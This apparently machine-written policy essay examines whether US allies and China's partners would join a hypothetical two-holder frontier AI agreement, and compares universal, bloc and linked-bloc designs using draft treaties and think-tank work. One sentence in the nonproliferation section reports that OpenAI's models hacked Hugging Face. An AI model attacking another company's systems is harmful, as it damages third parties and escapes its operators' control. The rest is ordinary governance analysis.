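# Why allies may accept one AI power's privilege and reject its rival's

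## What a two-holder AI agreement would ask of other states

A two-holder AI agreement would let the United States and China develop the most capable AI systems and would require every other member state to refrain from developing them. No such agreement exists, and Washington and Beijing are not negotiating one. The idea comes from draft AI treaties and from research that applies the history of nuclear weapons control to AI.

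The main political difficulty lies with states other than the US and China. American allies might tolerate a US lead in AI but refuse to endorse a Chinese one, and China's partners might do the reverse. If both did, a single worldwide agreement could be impossible, and two rival groups could form instead, each holding back on AI under its own leading power.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A *holder* is a state that an agreement allows to keep or develop frontier AI while others may not. The holder's *privilege* is whatever the agreement allows it to do that other members may not. This could range from training any model it likes to training large models under inspection. A *third state* is any state other than the United States and China.

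### Why the United States and China

The United States and China are the candidates because they are building the world's most advanced AI systems, as Sheehan (2026) describes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, which treats the frontier race as one between them. Most other states would therefore give up the option of building such systems later rather than shut down a working programme. This is a smaller request than disarmament, though it would immediately affect a country with ambitious AI companies.

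Some Chinese analysts share this view. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, argued in a May 2026 essay that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring other countries into an effective system of AI governance. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay.

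The two powers are unequal, most visibly in computing capacity. Sheehan writes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive despite having far less computing power because of US export controls. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in November 2026, saying that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, and that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending the export controls, so he may have overstated the gap. In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them, which suggests that he still sees China as a serious competitor.

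An agreement that named only the leading AI power as holder would give the other no reason to join. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect the same reaction to any AI proposal that locks in one country's advantage. Naming China as a second holder removes Beijing's objection, but America's allies may reject China's privilege even if they accept America's.

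### The nonproliferation bargain

In a nonproliferation agreement, a few states keep a dangerous technology and the rest forgo it in return for something. The best-known case is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states.

Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", an AI proposal that O'Keefe put forward in 2024 and modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of AI broadly, and jointly restricting the supply of essential inputs to states that stay outside. The most important input is advanced chips, whose role is similar to that of fissile material in nuclear control, because nobody can train a frontier model without large numbers of them. Members can therefore reward states that join by supplying chips and penalise those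 that don't by withholding them. O'Keefe's scheme relies on a club of technologically advanced states rather than two holders, but a two-holder agreement would need the same mechanisms.

An *inducement* is something a holder offers a state in return for holding back, such as access to the holder's models, a supply of chips, or military protection.

The inducement would probably have to be larger than in the nuclear case. Critics of the nuclear analogy, whose objections Hatz collects, point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still run nuclear power stations, but one that gives up frontier AI must rely on a holder to supply the most capable systems, which its hospitals, banks and armed forces all want. The critics add that AI development is hard to detect and that private companies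 do much of it, so a third state would also have to police its own firms and perhaps admit inspectors.

The value of access to a holder's model depends on the conditions attached to it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, whose safeguards blocked the work, and had then fought the attack with an open model from China. Open models also complicate any bargain of this kind. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so a third state could give up building frontier AI and still get something close to it from a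 holder that publishes its models.

Third states have noticed that such a bargain could limit their access to technology. Roytburg quotes Pakistan's warning to the Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China launched in July 2026. A similar complaint comes from within China, which would be one of the two holders. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, one of the experts in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, argues that a handful of technologically strong countries should not run AI governance as a "closed club", and that developing countries need a place in it.

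### Acceptance and recognition

A state can go along with a privilege it considers unfair. *Acceptance* means acting in line with a holder's privilege, whatever the state thinks of it. *Recognition* means treating that privilege as rightful in a text or formal act.

Current export controls offer an example of acceptance. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. If a Southeast Asian government let its data centres turn Chinese customers away under the new restrictions, it would be accepting American control over who may use the chips, even though it had signed nothing and its diplomats could still criticise the policy at summits. Export controls are not a two-holder agreement, but acceptance of a holder's privilege would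 look much the same.

Recognition requires a different kind of act. If Japan's parliament ratified a treaty that named China as one of two lawful developers of frontier AI, Japan would have recognised China's privilege, even if no Japanese company had planned a frontier model and the treaty changed nothing in Japanese laboratories.

Recognition is more than wording, since governments work hard to get it. Björn Jerdén, who directs the Swedish National China Centre, writes in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (2026), by Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, that one of Beijing's longstanding aims is a relationship in which the United States recognises China as a great power of equal stature. He judges that Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 brought some success on that symbolic level, through exceptional ceremony and lavish praise from President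 Trump, while the two sides announced no easing of export controls. A third state could instead give China practical compliance without recognition, by respecting its privilege in practice but declining to sign any text that calls the privilege legitimate.

### Three possible outcomes

A **universal two-holder regime** would be one set of rules, open to all states, under which only the United States and China are holders. Japan and Pakistan would sign the same text, so each would accept the privilege of both the power it trusts and the one it trusts less or not at all.

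With **two unconnected restraint blocs**, each holder would lead its own group of states that forgo frontier AI. Japan would make its promise to Washington and Pakistan to Beijing, so neither would have to take a position on the other bloc's leader. WAICO might form the core of China's bloc, and Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains, the core of the American one. But the United States and China would have no agreement with each other, so each could build as fast as it liked, give powerful models to its own partners, and try to win over the other's members with better terms.

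**Linked blocs** would be the same two groups with an added agreement between the two holders. That agreement might cap the systems that either holder trains, or forbid both from passing frontier models to anyone else. Japan would still owe its promise to Washington alone. Recognition would be required from two governments instead of dozens, since the United States would have to sign a text that gives China a privileged place and China would have to do the same for the United States. This would be convenient for third states, but they would lose control. If Japan suspected a member of the Chinese bloc of building a frontier model, it would have to ask Washington to raise the matter, because Japan would have no agreement of its own with Beijing.

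### Where the US–China talks stand

American and Chinese officials talked about AI more in 2026 than they had for some time. They had held an official dialogue in May 2024, and later that year their governments agreed that human control over nuclear weapons was important. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, formal discussion of AI risks then stopped until 2026.

After Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The ministry gave no details of its scope, but Bessent described talks "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. He used the language of nonproliferation, but the target is groups such as terrorists and criminals, and keeping a model away from them does not require any other government to give up building one.

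Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 20 September he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, with chip export controls not up for negotiation (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI.

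Xi's state visit that week turned the proposal into a written commitment. The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the AI item seventh. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said that both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese list used "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet did not define what would count as an incident.

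The US administration wanted to limit what the dialogue could become. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A universal two-holder regime would be global governance in the ordinary sense of the term, which the US, one of the regime's two intended beneficiaries, currently opposes.

Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose more fully in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

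Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed on one point, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

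Nothing in the public record of these meetings divides the world into states that may build frontier AI and states that may not. Even a modest binding deal between the two powers looks distant. Sheehan thinks that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. He recommends that each country improve safety on its own track while the two exchange information, which he explicitly presents as a humbler course than a nonproliferation treaty for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, draw a similar conclusion from the history of the NPT. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. They doubt that a multilateral AI agreement will have a comparable basis until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. No third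 state has yet had to respond to a two-holder agreement, so any forecast of the responses has to draw on how governments have behaved when the stakes were similar.

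## The case that acceptance by bloc would split restraint in two

The simplest forecast is that other states would judge a two-holder agreement by their own alliances. A universal regime would then fail because too few states would sign it, and restraint could survive only within each of the two blocs.

### Why an ally would treat the two holders differently

Japan relies on American forces to help deter China. An American lead in AI strengthens those forces, while a Chinese lead strengthens the forces Japan wants to deter. Several contributors to *Indo-Pacific perspectives on the prospect of a US-China G2*, a Brookings Institution collection edited by Hass, Kim and Solís, describe this kind of dependence on the United States. John Lee writes that Australia has "no alternative to the United States" for constraining Beijing. Jae Ho Chung expects that South Korea would pick its treaty ally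 over China if it had to choose. According to the collection's passage on Japan, Tokyo wants allied AI capabilities to keep pace with China's so that no strategic gap opens in the region.

Lee and Chung were not writing about an AI treaty, and both qualify their arguments. Lee reports that Canberra worries that it sees little of Trump's dealings with Beijing. Chung thinks Seoul may be more tempted to appease China if the United States seems distant. An American lead reassures an ally only while the ally expects Washington to use that lead on its behalf.

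Washington can also offer an ally more than Beijing can in return for restraint. Beijing could supply Japan with models, but not with protection against China. Even so, access to American models is not fully dependable. Garcia-Herrero and Dutta, in *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement*, recall that Washington gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off two of its most capable models everywhere outside the United States. Supporters of the bloc view can argue that this gives states that already depend on American models good reason to want a written promise of access, and that a US-led bloc is the obvious place to get one.

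Endorsing the rival could also weaken allies' case for export controls. Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all cooperate with American controls on chip exports to China, partly because they share Washington's concern about Chinese capabilities. If the Dutch government signed a treaty that named China as a lawful developer of frontier AI, Beijing could ask why ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, still may not sell them to Chinese factories. The Netherlands could answer that the treaty permits China to build frontier AI without obliging anyone to help, but its position would be harder to defend than before.

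Territorial disputes raise a similar worry. China claims Taiwan, contests the Senkaku Islands with Japan and presses its claims against the Philippines in the South China Sea. An AI treaty would concede none of these claims, but Beijing has long tied its status as a great power to respect for what it calls its core interests. Ngeow Chow Bing, writing on Malaysia in the Brookings collection, recalls that China asked for that respect in its earlier formula for relations with Washington, the "New Type of Great Power Relations". He thinks Trump's talk of a "G2", a world with two leading powers, could end up close to that formula, with a tacit acceptance of spheres of influence.

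Governments near China have reason to take this seriously. A commentary from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, argues that Trump will sacrifice allies' interests to get a deal and names Taiwan and Japan as the most exposed. Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) warns that his comments on Taiwan after the May summit could erode trust among US allies. In a calmer Brookings essay, Yu-Jie Chen acknowledges the fear that Taiwan could become a bargaining chip, but points to the $11 billion arms package of December 2025 as a sign that American support continues.

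### How much of the argument carries over to China's partners

Fear of the other side's lead carries over most easily, at least for states in open conflict with Washington. Iran, for example, has strong reason to fear more capable American AI. Semafor's *What Asia fears more than a US-China showdown* notes that American forces had used up long-range missiles in Iran by May 2026, and that Iran has relied on Chinese oil purchases as an economic lifeline.

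China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, so its other partners have no such guarantee of protection. China buys Iran's oil but has not promised to defend Iran. A Chinese lead may therefore look less threatening to Iran than an American one without making Iran much safer.

China can also offer access to AI, but in a different form. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) observes that Chinese models can reshape the global order without beating the best American ones, so long as they are useful, available and widely adopted. They are also cheap, with DeepSeek's V4 Flash costing $0.14 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But many Chinese models are open-weight, so Beijing cannot take them back from a state that leaves its bloc. These models win users for Chinese technology but give Beijing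 little leverage over those users. China would need to offer something scarcer, such as chips or its best unreleased models, to have an inducement that it can withdraw.

Endorsing the rival power would harm China's partners in only some of the ways it would harm US allies. Pakistan would weaken its complaint about the denial of technology if it signed a text that gives the United States a privileged place. But most of China's partners have no territorial dispute with the United States, and some of China's neighbours are wary of it. Klaus Heinrich Raditio writes in the Brookings collection that Chinese behaviour in the South China Sea has long made Indonesia cautious about military cooperation with Beijing. Indonesia still ordered 42 Chinese fighter jets in October 2025, and it has joined both BRICS, which includes China, and Trump's "Board of Peace".

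Such countries do not look like loyal members of a Chinese bloc. Selina Ho surveyed elites in six Southeast Asian states and found that they regard Chinese influence as inevitable but do not want Chinese dominance. In the terms used here, these countries might accept China's privilege and still decline to recognise it.

China's public position adds a further difficulty, because Beijing could hardly reconcile it with a demand that its partners refuse to recognise the United States. When Trump revived the term "G2" in 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that China would continue to practise "true multilateralism" (Fortune, 2025). *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft State Department letter leaked in August 2026, telling 35 partner states that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The state newspaper Global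 Times responded with *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), which condemned the American demand and presented China's offer as openness and shared development. China's bloc would probably form more loosely than the American one, around technology and shared resentment of export controls.

### García Herrero's forecast

Alicia García Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, described a split of this kind in the week of Xi's state visit to Washington. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), she concludes that the summit points to other countries ignoring Europe's AI rules rather than adopting them. In that case, the United States and China would manage their AI incidents between themselves, American allies would join a US-led club, the Global South would join a China-led one, and Brussels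 would be left regulating products that Europe does not make.

Her reasoning is mainly economic. China is narrowing the gap in advanced models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would hold it back just as its advantages start to show. American companies would suffer from a slowdown that applied only to them. Neither government therefore has much reason to agree to more than an incident line, and other countries have little influence on either. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed a slower pace of AI development on 16 September, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. García Herrero writes that this was ignored at the summit.

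Members of her clubs share a leader and a source of technology, but nothing in the forecast obliges them to give up frontier AI, so the clubs are not restraint blocs. The link between the two leaders is a channel for reporting incidents, which does not limit what either side may build. She also expects the technological divide to be incomplete, having argued three weeks earlier in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) that governments can ring-fence hardware supply chains but that software is too porous for a clean break. She does not want the outcome she predicts and, with Dutta, calls for a nonaligned movement of countries that cannot rival either power alone.

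### Belfield's constructive version

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a division that governments would create deliberately. His plan starts with national rules for the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would then set common safeguards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. He sees an advantage in including China, because a shared forum could keep either side from undercutting the other on safety. But he thinks an agency of US allies alone is more likely, given the general antagonism, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage.

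The Secure Chips Agreement would give this agency some leverage. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards. Belfield takes the idea from the NPT, whose members may not export nuclear material to states outside its inspection system. He expects it to work because chips go out of date too quickly for any country to rely on a stockpile for long, and because very few companies make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control. The key firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could run the scheme.

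Those governments would begin with a registry that records who owns each advanced chip. They would add random audits to catch smuggling, and later require security features on the chips. One such feature checks a chip's location by timing its response to a signal. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase.

Under this agreement, any compliant member could buy chips and train large models, and even China could in principle regain access by meeting the safeguards, so the agreement does not by itself create an American privilege. Belfield admits that critics may still call the scheme unfair, as they do the NPT, and that chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

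The privilege comes with the US-led allied public-private partnership, in which the American government, democratic allies and leading Western companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, where allies help fund an American-led project and receive access according to their tier. Allies would supply funds, chip-making capacity, researchers and cheap electricity. The United States would host and guard the computing clusters and make the final decisions. It would notify or consult its allies, who would probably have no vote but could leave.

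The partnership would start with a pilot project and grow with each generation of models. Chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, and eventually perhaps exclusively, to give separate company and national projects a strong reason to join. Member states would use the models remotely or through licensed organisations that hold copies. In practice the partnership would be a restraint bloc, with allies giving up independent frontier AI in exchange for access.

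The allies would have some bargaining power. Belfield imagines a rival project without the United States that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian talent. He considers it a poor second best, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China.

Belfield would keep adversaries out of the partnership because he judges the risk of espionage and theft unacceptable. Chip restrictions would continue to keep China from competing at the frontier. He recognises that this could alarm Beijing, and argues that a state with no hope of winning the race can submit, negotiate or threaten escalation. The partnership should make negotiation easier. A project with many participants is hard to keep secret, and its managers would already have to tell members when a training run begins and how much computing power it uses. The managers could share some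 of this information with China, along with redacted safety assessments.

From there the two sides could move towards arms-control-style agreements, with inspections and remote monitoring. Belfield's model is START, the series of treaties under which the United States and Russia verified limits on each other's nuclear arsenals. He leaves the design of a "new START for AI" to later work.

The result would resemble linked blocs, except that Belfield designs only the American one. He treats China as an excluded rival and doesn't discuss the states that might align with it. His plan also relies on chip restrictions to hold China back, an assumption that has weakened since 2024. García Herrero reports that American models' share of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, fell from about 70% a year before she wrote to about 30% by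 September 2026. American labs still dominate the expensive end of the market, but a China with popular models can attract its own partners and has less reason to negotiate as the losing side.

### Writers who oppose a Chinese share in managing world order

American and allied writers who object to treating China as a joint manager of world affairs also support the bloc view. Jagannath Panda, who works at a Swedish security institute, warns in the Washington Examiner's *The great danger of allowing China to co-manage global order* (2026) that an informal G2 would sideline democratic allies and legitimise China's ambitions to revise the existing order. Inside Story quotes Mira Rapp-Hooper, who advised President Biden on Asia, as saying that the term "plays very poorly in countries like Japan, Australia and India". The Taipei Times (2025) cautioned that talk of shared global governance might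 alarm Taiwan, the Philippines, Australia, India and Japan.

Chellaney (2026), in *A striking reversal in America's China policy*, describes an old Japanese nightmare in which Washington and Beijing settle matters without consulting Tokyo. He fears a gradual erosion, though he does not expect Trump to abandon Japan outright. A two-holder AI treaty would fit that fear if the two powers drafted it and then asked Japan to sign.

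Most of these writers accept that Washington must talk to Beijing. Panda calls strategic communication necessary, and the Taipei Times says the same of sustained engagement. They object to the status that joint management would confer, so they could probably accept an AI incident line and still oppose a treaty that named two lawful holders. Even Kishore Mahbubani and Li Li, who want American and Chinese leadership on global problems, reject "co-hegemony" in The Straits Times' *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (2026).

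### The premises the view needs

The bloc view rests on three premises about American allies. If all three hold, a universal two-holder regime fails. A second bloc would form under China only if China's partners roughly mirrored the American allies' behavior, which is harder to show.

To accept the American lead, allies would have to do more than prefer the United States to China. Japan, whose government counts AI among 17 strategic sectors it wants to build up, would have to give up developing the most advanced AI and trust the United States to supply it.

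*Allies refuse China's lead.* This premise requires allies to object strongly enough to stay out of a treaty that recognises China's privilege. A universal regime might bring Chinese laboratories under inspection, which Japan would value. The premise holds only if Japan would rather give up those inspections than recognise China's privilege.

*One regime requires allies to endorse both holders.* Beijing's wish for equal standing gives this premise some support. James Lewis stresses that wish in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), and Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. An agreement that Beijing would sign therefore probably has to treat the two powers as equals. The premise also assumes that Japan could not join such an agreement without endorsing China's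 place in it.

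## The case that each holder can bring its own allies into one agreement

An American ally that would refuse an AI treaty from Beijing might sign the same treaty if Washington asked it to. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) writes that a regime to restrain AI could plausibly rest on a US–China agreement, "with each bringing in their respective allies". Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction.

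His regime would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation. States would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip, restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and let their rivals check all of this. People could keep using existing models.

Barnett argues briefly that because the United States and China are the main developers of AI and the dominant geopolitical powers, one difficult agreement between them could bring in many other governments. He says this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, leaving more governments to satisfy, or if the world became more multipolar, with fewer states clearly aligned with either power. A war between the United States and China would be worse still, because it would rule out even basic diplomacy and might push both sides to build faster.

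Frontier AI development has not spread far. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, the next closest state. But Barnett also reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Multipolarity is further along, since neither the United States nor China could simply bring in a country such as Indonesia, which deals with both. Barnett's claim fits Japan or Australia much better than Southeast Asia.

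He does not explain how Washington would persuade Tokyo. A year earlier, Barnett and Scher (2025) had listed that problem among the open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and suggested some mix of rewards, penalties and agreement about the risks. The draft agreement they published with two MIRI colleagues in November 2025 is more specific.

### Who would run the agreement

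*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. It includes fifteen articles of treaty language with commentary, and admits that the political will to adopt the agreement does not yet exist.

They want worldwide membership because a halt by the leaders alone would not last. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in around six months. If both powers paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

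An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. The Council would set policy and the budget, appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work, and approve short-notice inspections. It would act by consensus, so each country would have a veto. Other members of the agreement could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them. The Council's own amendments would take effect without anyone else's vote. All members could attend a review conference every three years.

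The authors expect the Council may grow to include other states with significant power or leverage over AI. But adding a seat would change the governance structure, which requires the Council's consent, so Beijing could block Japan and Washington could block Russia. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers.

An earlier version by the same team gave other states more say. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, each member has one vote in a conference that sets policy and elects ten of the fifteen council members. The other five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions need only a majority. Japan could have voted and stood for election under that text. The later draft gives up this equality on the reasoning that an agreement adapts faster when fewer parties have to approve a change.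 It does spare other members the regular budget, which only Council members pay for.

### How other states would join

The draft's appendix describes one possible path to membership. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other in confidence about their most consequential systems, and give notice of major training runs. Other countries could adopt the same reporting formats and make their own commitments while the two powers negotiated binding limits, and a formal agreement would follow.

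Scher and colleagues think such a coalition could attract "nearly all other states, even if some are reluctant", because of the two leaders' influence. According to a later MIRI post on states that stay outside, most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, so each power has something to offer or withhold.

The alliances would matter only for getting countries to sign. Japan and Pakistan would sign the same text and be subject to the same Council, so the draft is much closer to a universal two-holder regime than to linked blocs. Washington could make signing worthwhile for Japan, but Japan would still have to deal with China afterwards.

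### Chinese inspectors in Japanese laboratories

The verification rules show how much dealing with China would be involved. The draft sets two thresholds, measured in the arithmetic operations used in a training run. Anyone may train a model freely below 10²² operations, and training above 10²⁴ is banned except for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week, so the range between the thresholds covers much ordinary university and company research.

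Suppose a laboratory in Tokyo wanted to train a model in that range. It would have to report its code and data to the technical body and get written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Either could refuse or demand changes. The same rule would put a Chinese inspector in California and an American one in Shanghai. Japan would have no inspector with comparable power anywhere.

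The United States and China would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in organisations whose work comes close to banned research. The technical body would pass what it learned to both countries unfiltered. Japan could use its own intelligence services and request an inspection of a suspicious Chinese site, with access due within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council approves inspections by consensus, so China could block the request. Japan would then have to depend on American intelligence, much as it does now.

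Chinese inspection of Japanese laboratories would probably trouble Tokyo more than any sentence in a preamble about China's status. One remedy is to let only American inspectors supervise Japanese laboratories while Chinese inspectors supervise Pakistani ones. But China would then have to take Washington's word about an American ally. The proposal gives the two powers independent means of verification because little trust is expected between them, so Beijing might well refuse.

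Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing does not treat it as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does with nuclear safeguards.

### What members would receive and what refusers would face

The main inducement is access to chips. Only members could own or operate large clusters of AI chips, and would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Members could continue to run existing AI systems and develop specialised ones, such as systems for drug discovery. MIRI also proposes access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and technical and financial help for poorer countries.

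Chip-making equipment would be harder to obtain, because each transfer would need the Council's consensus. Washington could continue to stop ASML from selling its best machines to Chinese factories, and the Dutch government would not have to defend the refusal alone. But Beijing could also stop ASML from equipping a new factory in Japan or South Korea, a power that no American ally gives China today.

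Partners can already get some of the inducements without promising restraint. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes what each power offers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the United States promotes exports of the full range of AI technology to allies, from chips to applications. In its own action plan of the same year, China promises open-source cooperation and help with building AI capacity in the Global South. An inducement can reward restraint only if states that refuse restraint go without it, so Washington would have to start withholding chips it now wants to sell to its allies.

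A state that stayed outside would lose its supply of chips and would fall further behind as its existing ones aged. MIRI also proposes that members ban imports of AI services from such states. It recommends sanctions and visa bans against countries that hold many advanced chips and refuse to join.

Harsher measures would apply to a state that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. Any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres after trying diplomacy and sanctions, or at once in an emergency. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. If India stayed outside the agreement and China struck an Indian data centre on credible evidence of a banned project, Japan would be bound not to treat the strike as a provocation. The Council would review the strike, but China could veto a finding against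 itself.

Leaving would also be expensive. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. For South Korea, whose companies Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need, this would mean dismantling a major industry. A government that doubted either of the two leading powers would have good reason to hesitate before signing.

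### A cap on everyone, including the two leaders

The draft would heavily restrict the United States and China as well as Japan. Its upper threshold would bar all three from training new models with more than 10²⁴ operations or putting more than 10²³ into further training of old ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is already above the cap. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes this as the main difference from nonproliferation, because the draft would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating the dangerous technology.

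The two powers would therefore be holders only in a weak sense. Their companies would keep the frontier models they had already trained but could not build better ones. Most of the two powers' remaining privilege would lie in governing the agreement.

A bargain that let the two powers keep advancing would give them far more. An example on the American side is Belfield's partnership, in which the United States and its allies keep training frontier models together. If a treaty exempted both powers in this way, Chinese models could improve every year with Japan's formal consent, and China's armed forces could use them.

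Under a cap, Chinese training would stop at the same point as American training, and American inspectors would check that it had. This would remove much of the military case against signing. A Japanese government could tell its voters that it had agreed to limit China, which is easier to defend than an agreement to let China pull ahead.

The cap does less to limit China's authority. Chinese inspectors would still approve Japanese training runs, and Beijing would still have a veto over the rules. The halt is also meant to be temporary. The plan's last stage is the safe development of superintelligence, and the Council would have to agree before anyone lifted the restrictions. Japan could give up its own programme during the halt, and Washington and Beijing could then decide between themselves who might start again.

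Allies would also lose something. If the United States stopped building better models, it could not offer them to Japan as a reward for restraint, and the American lead that reassures Japan would stop growing. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The cap would thus help most with an ally that fears Chinese military power and least with one that objects to Chinese officials having a say in its affairs, and Japan has reason to do both.

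### When a state would join

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A state joins if

B + T > C + R

Here B is what the state gains from the restraint of others, and T is the inducement. C is what the state loses by forgoing frontier AI, and R is what it loses by endorsing the rival power. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative and use an arbitrary scale. For an American ally with some AI industry of its own, B = 4, T = 3 and C = 5.

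Suppose first that Washington and Beijing offer one treaty that names both as holders. The ally must endorse China directly, so R is high, at 3. The ally's gains are 7 and its costs are 8, so it refuses.

Now suppose the ally bargains separately with Washington, as it would under linked blocs. It still sees its protector recognise China, but it doesn't sign any such recognition itself, so R falls to 0.5. The drawbacks of joining fall to 5.5, and the ally joins.

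If the two powers have no agreement, the ally does not have to endorse China even indirectly, so R is 0. But nothing restrains China or its partners. The ally gains only from its own bloc's restraint, so B falls to 1, and the ally refuses unless Washington raises the inducement above 4.

| Design | B | T | C | R | B + T − C − R | Does the ally join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty naming both holders | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | −1 | No |
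| Separate bargains plus a US–China agreement | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | +1.5 | Yes |
| Two unconnected blocs | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −1 | Only if T rises above 4 |

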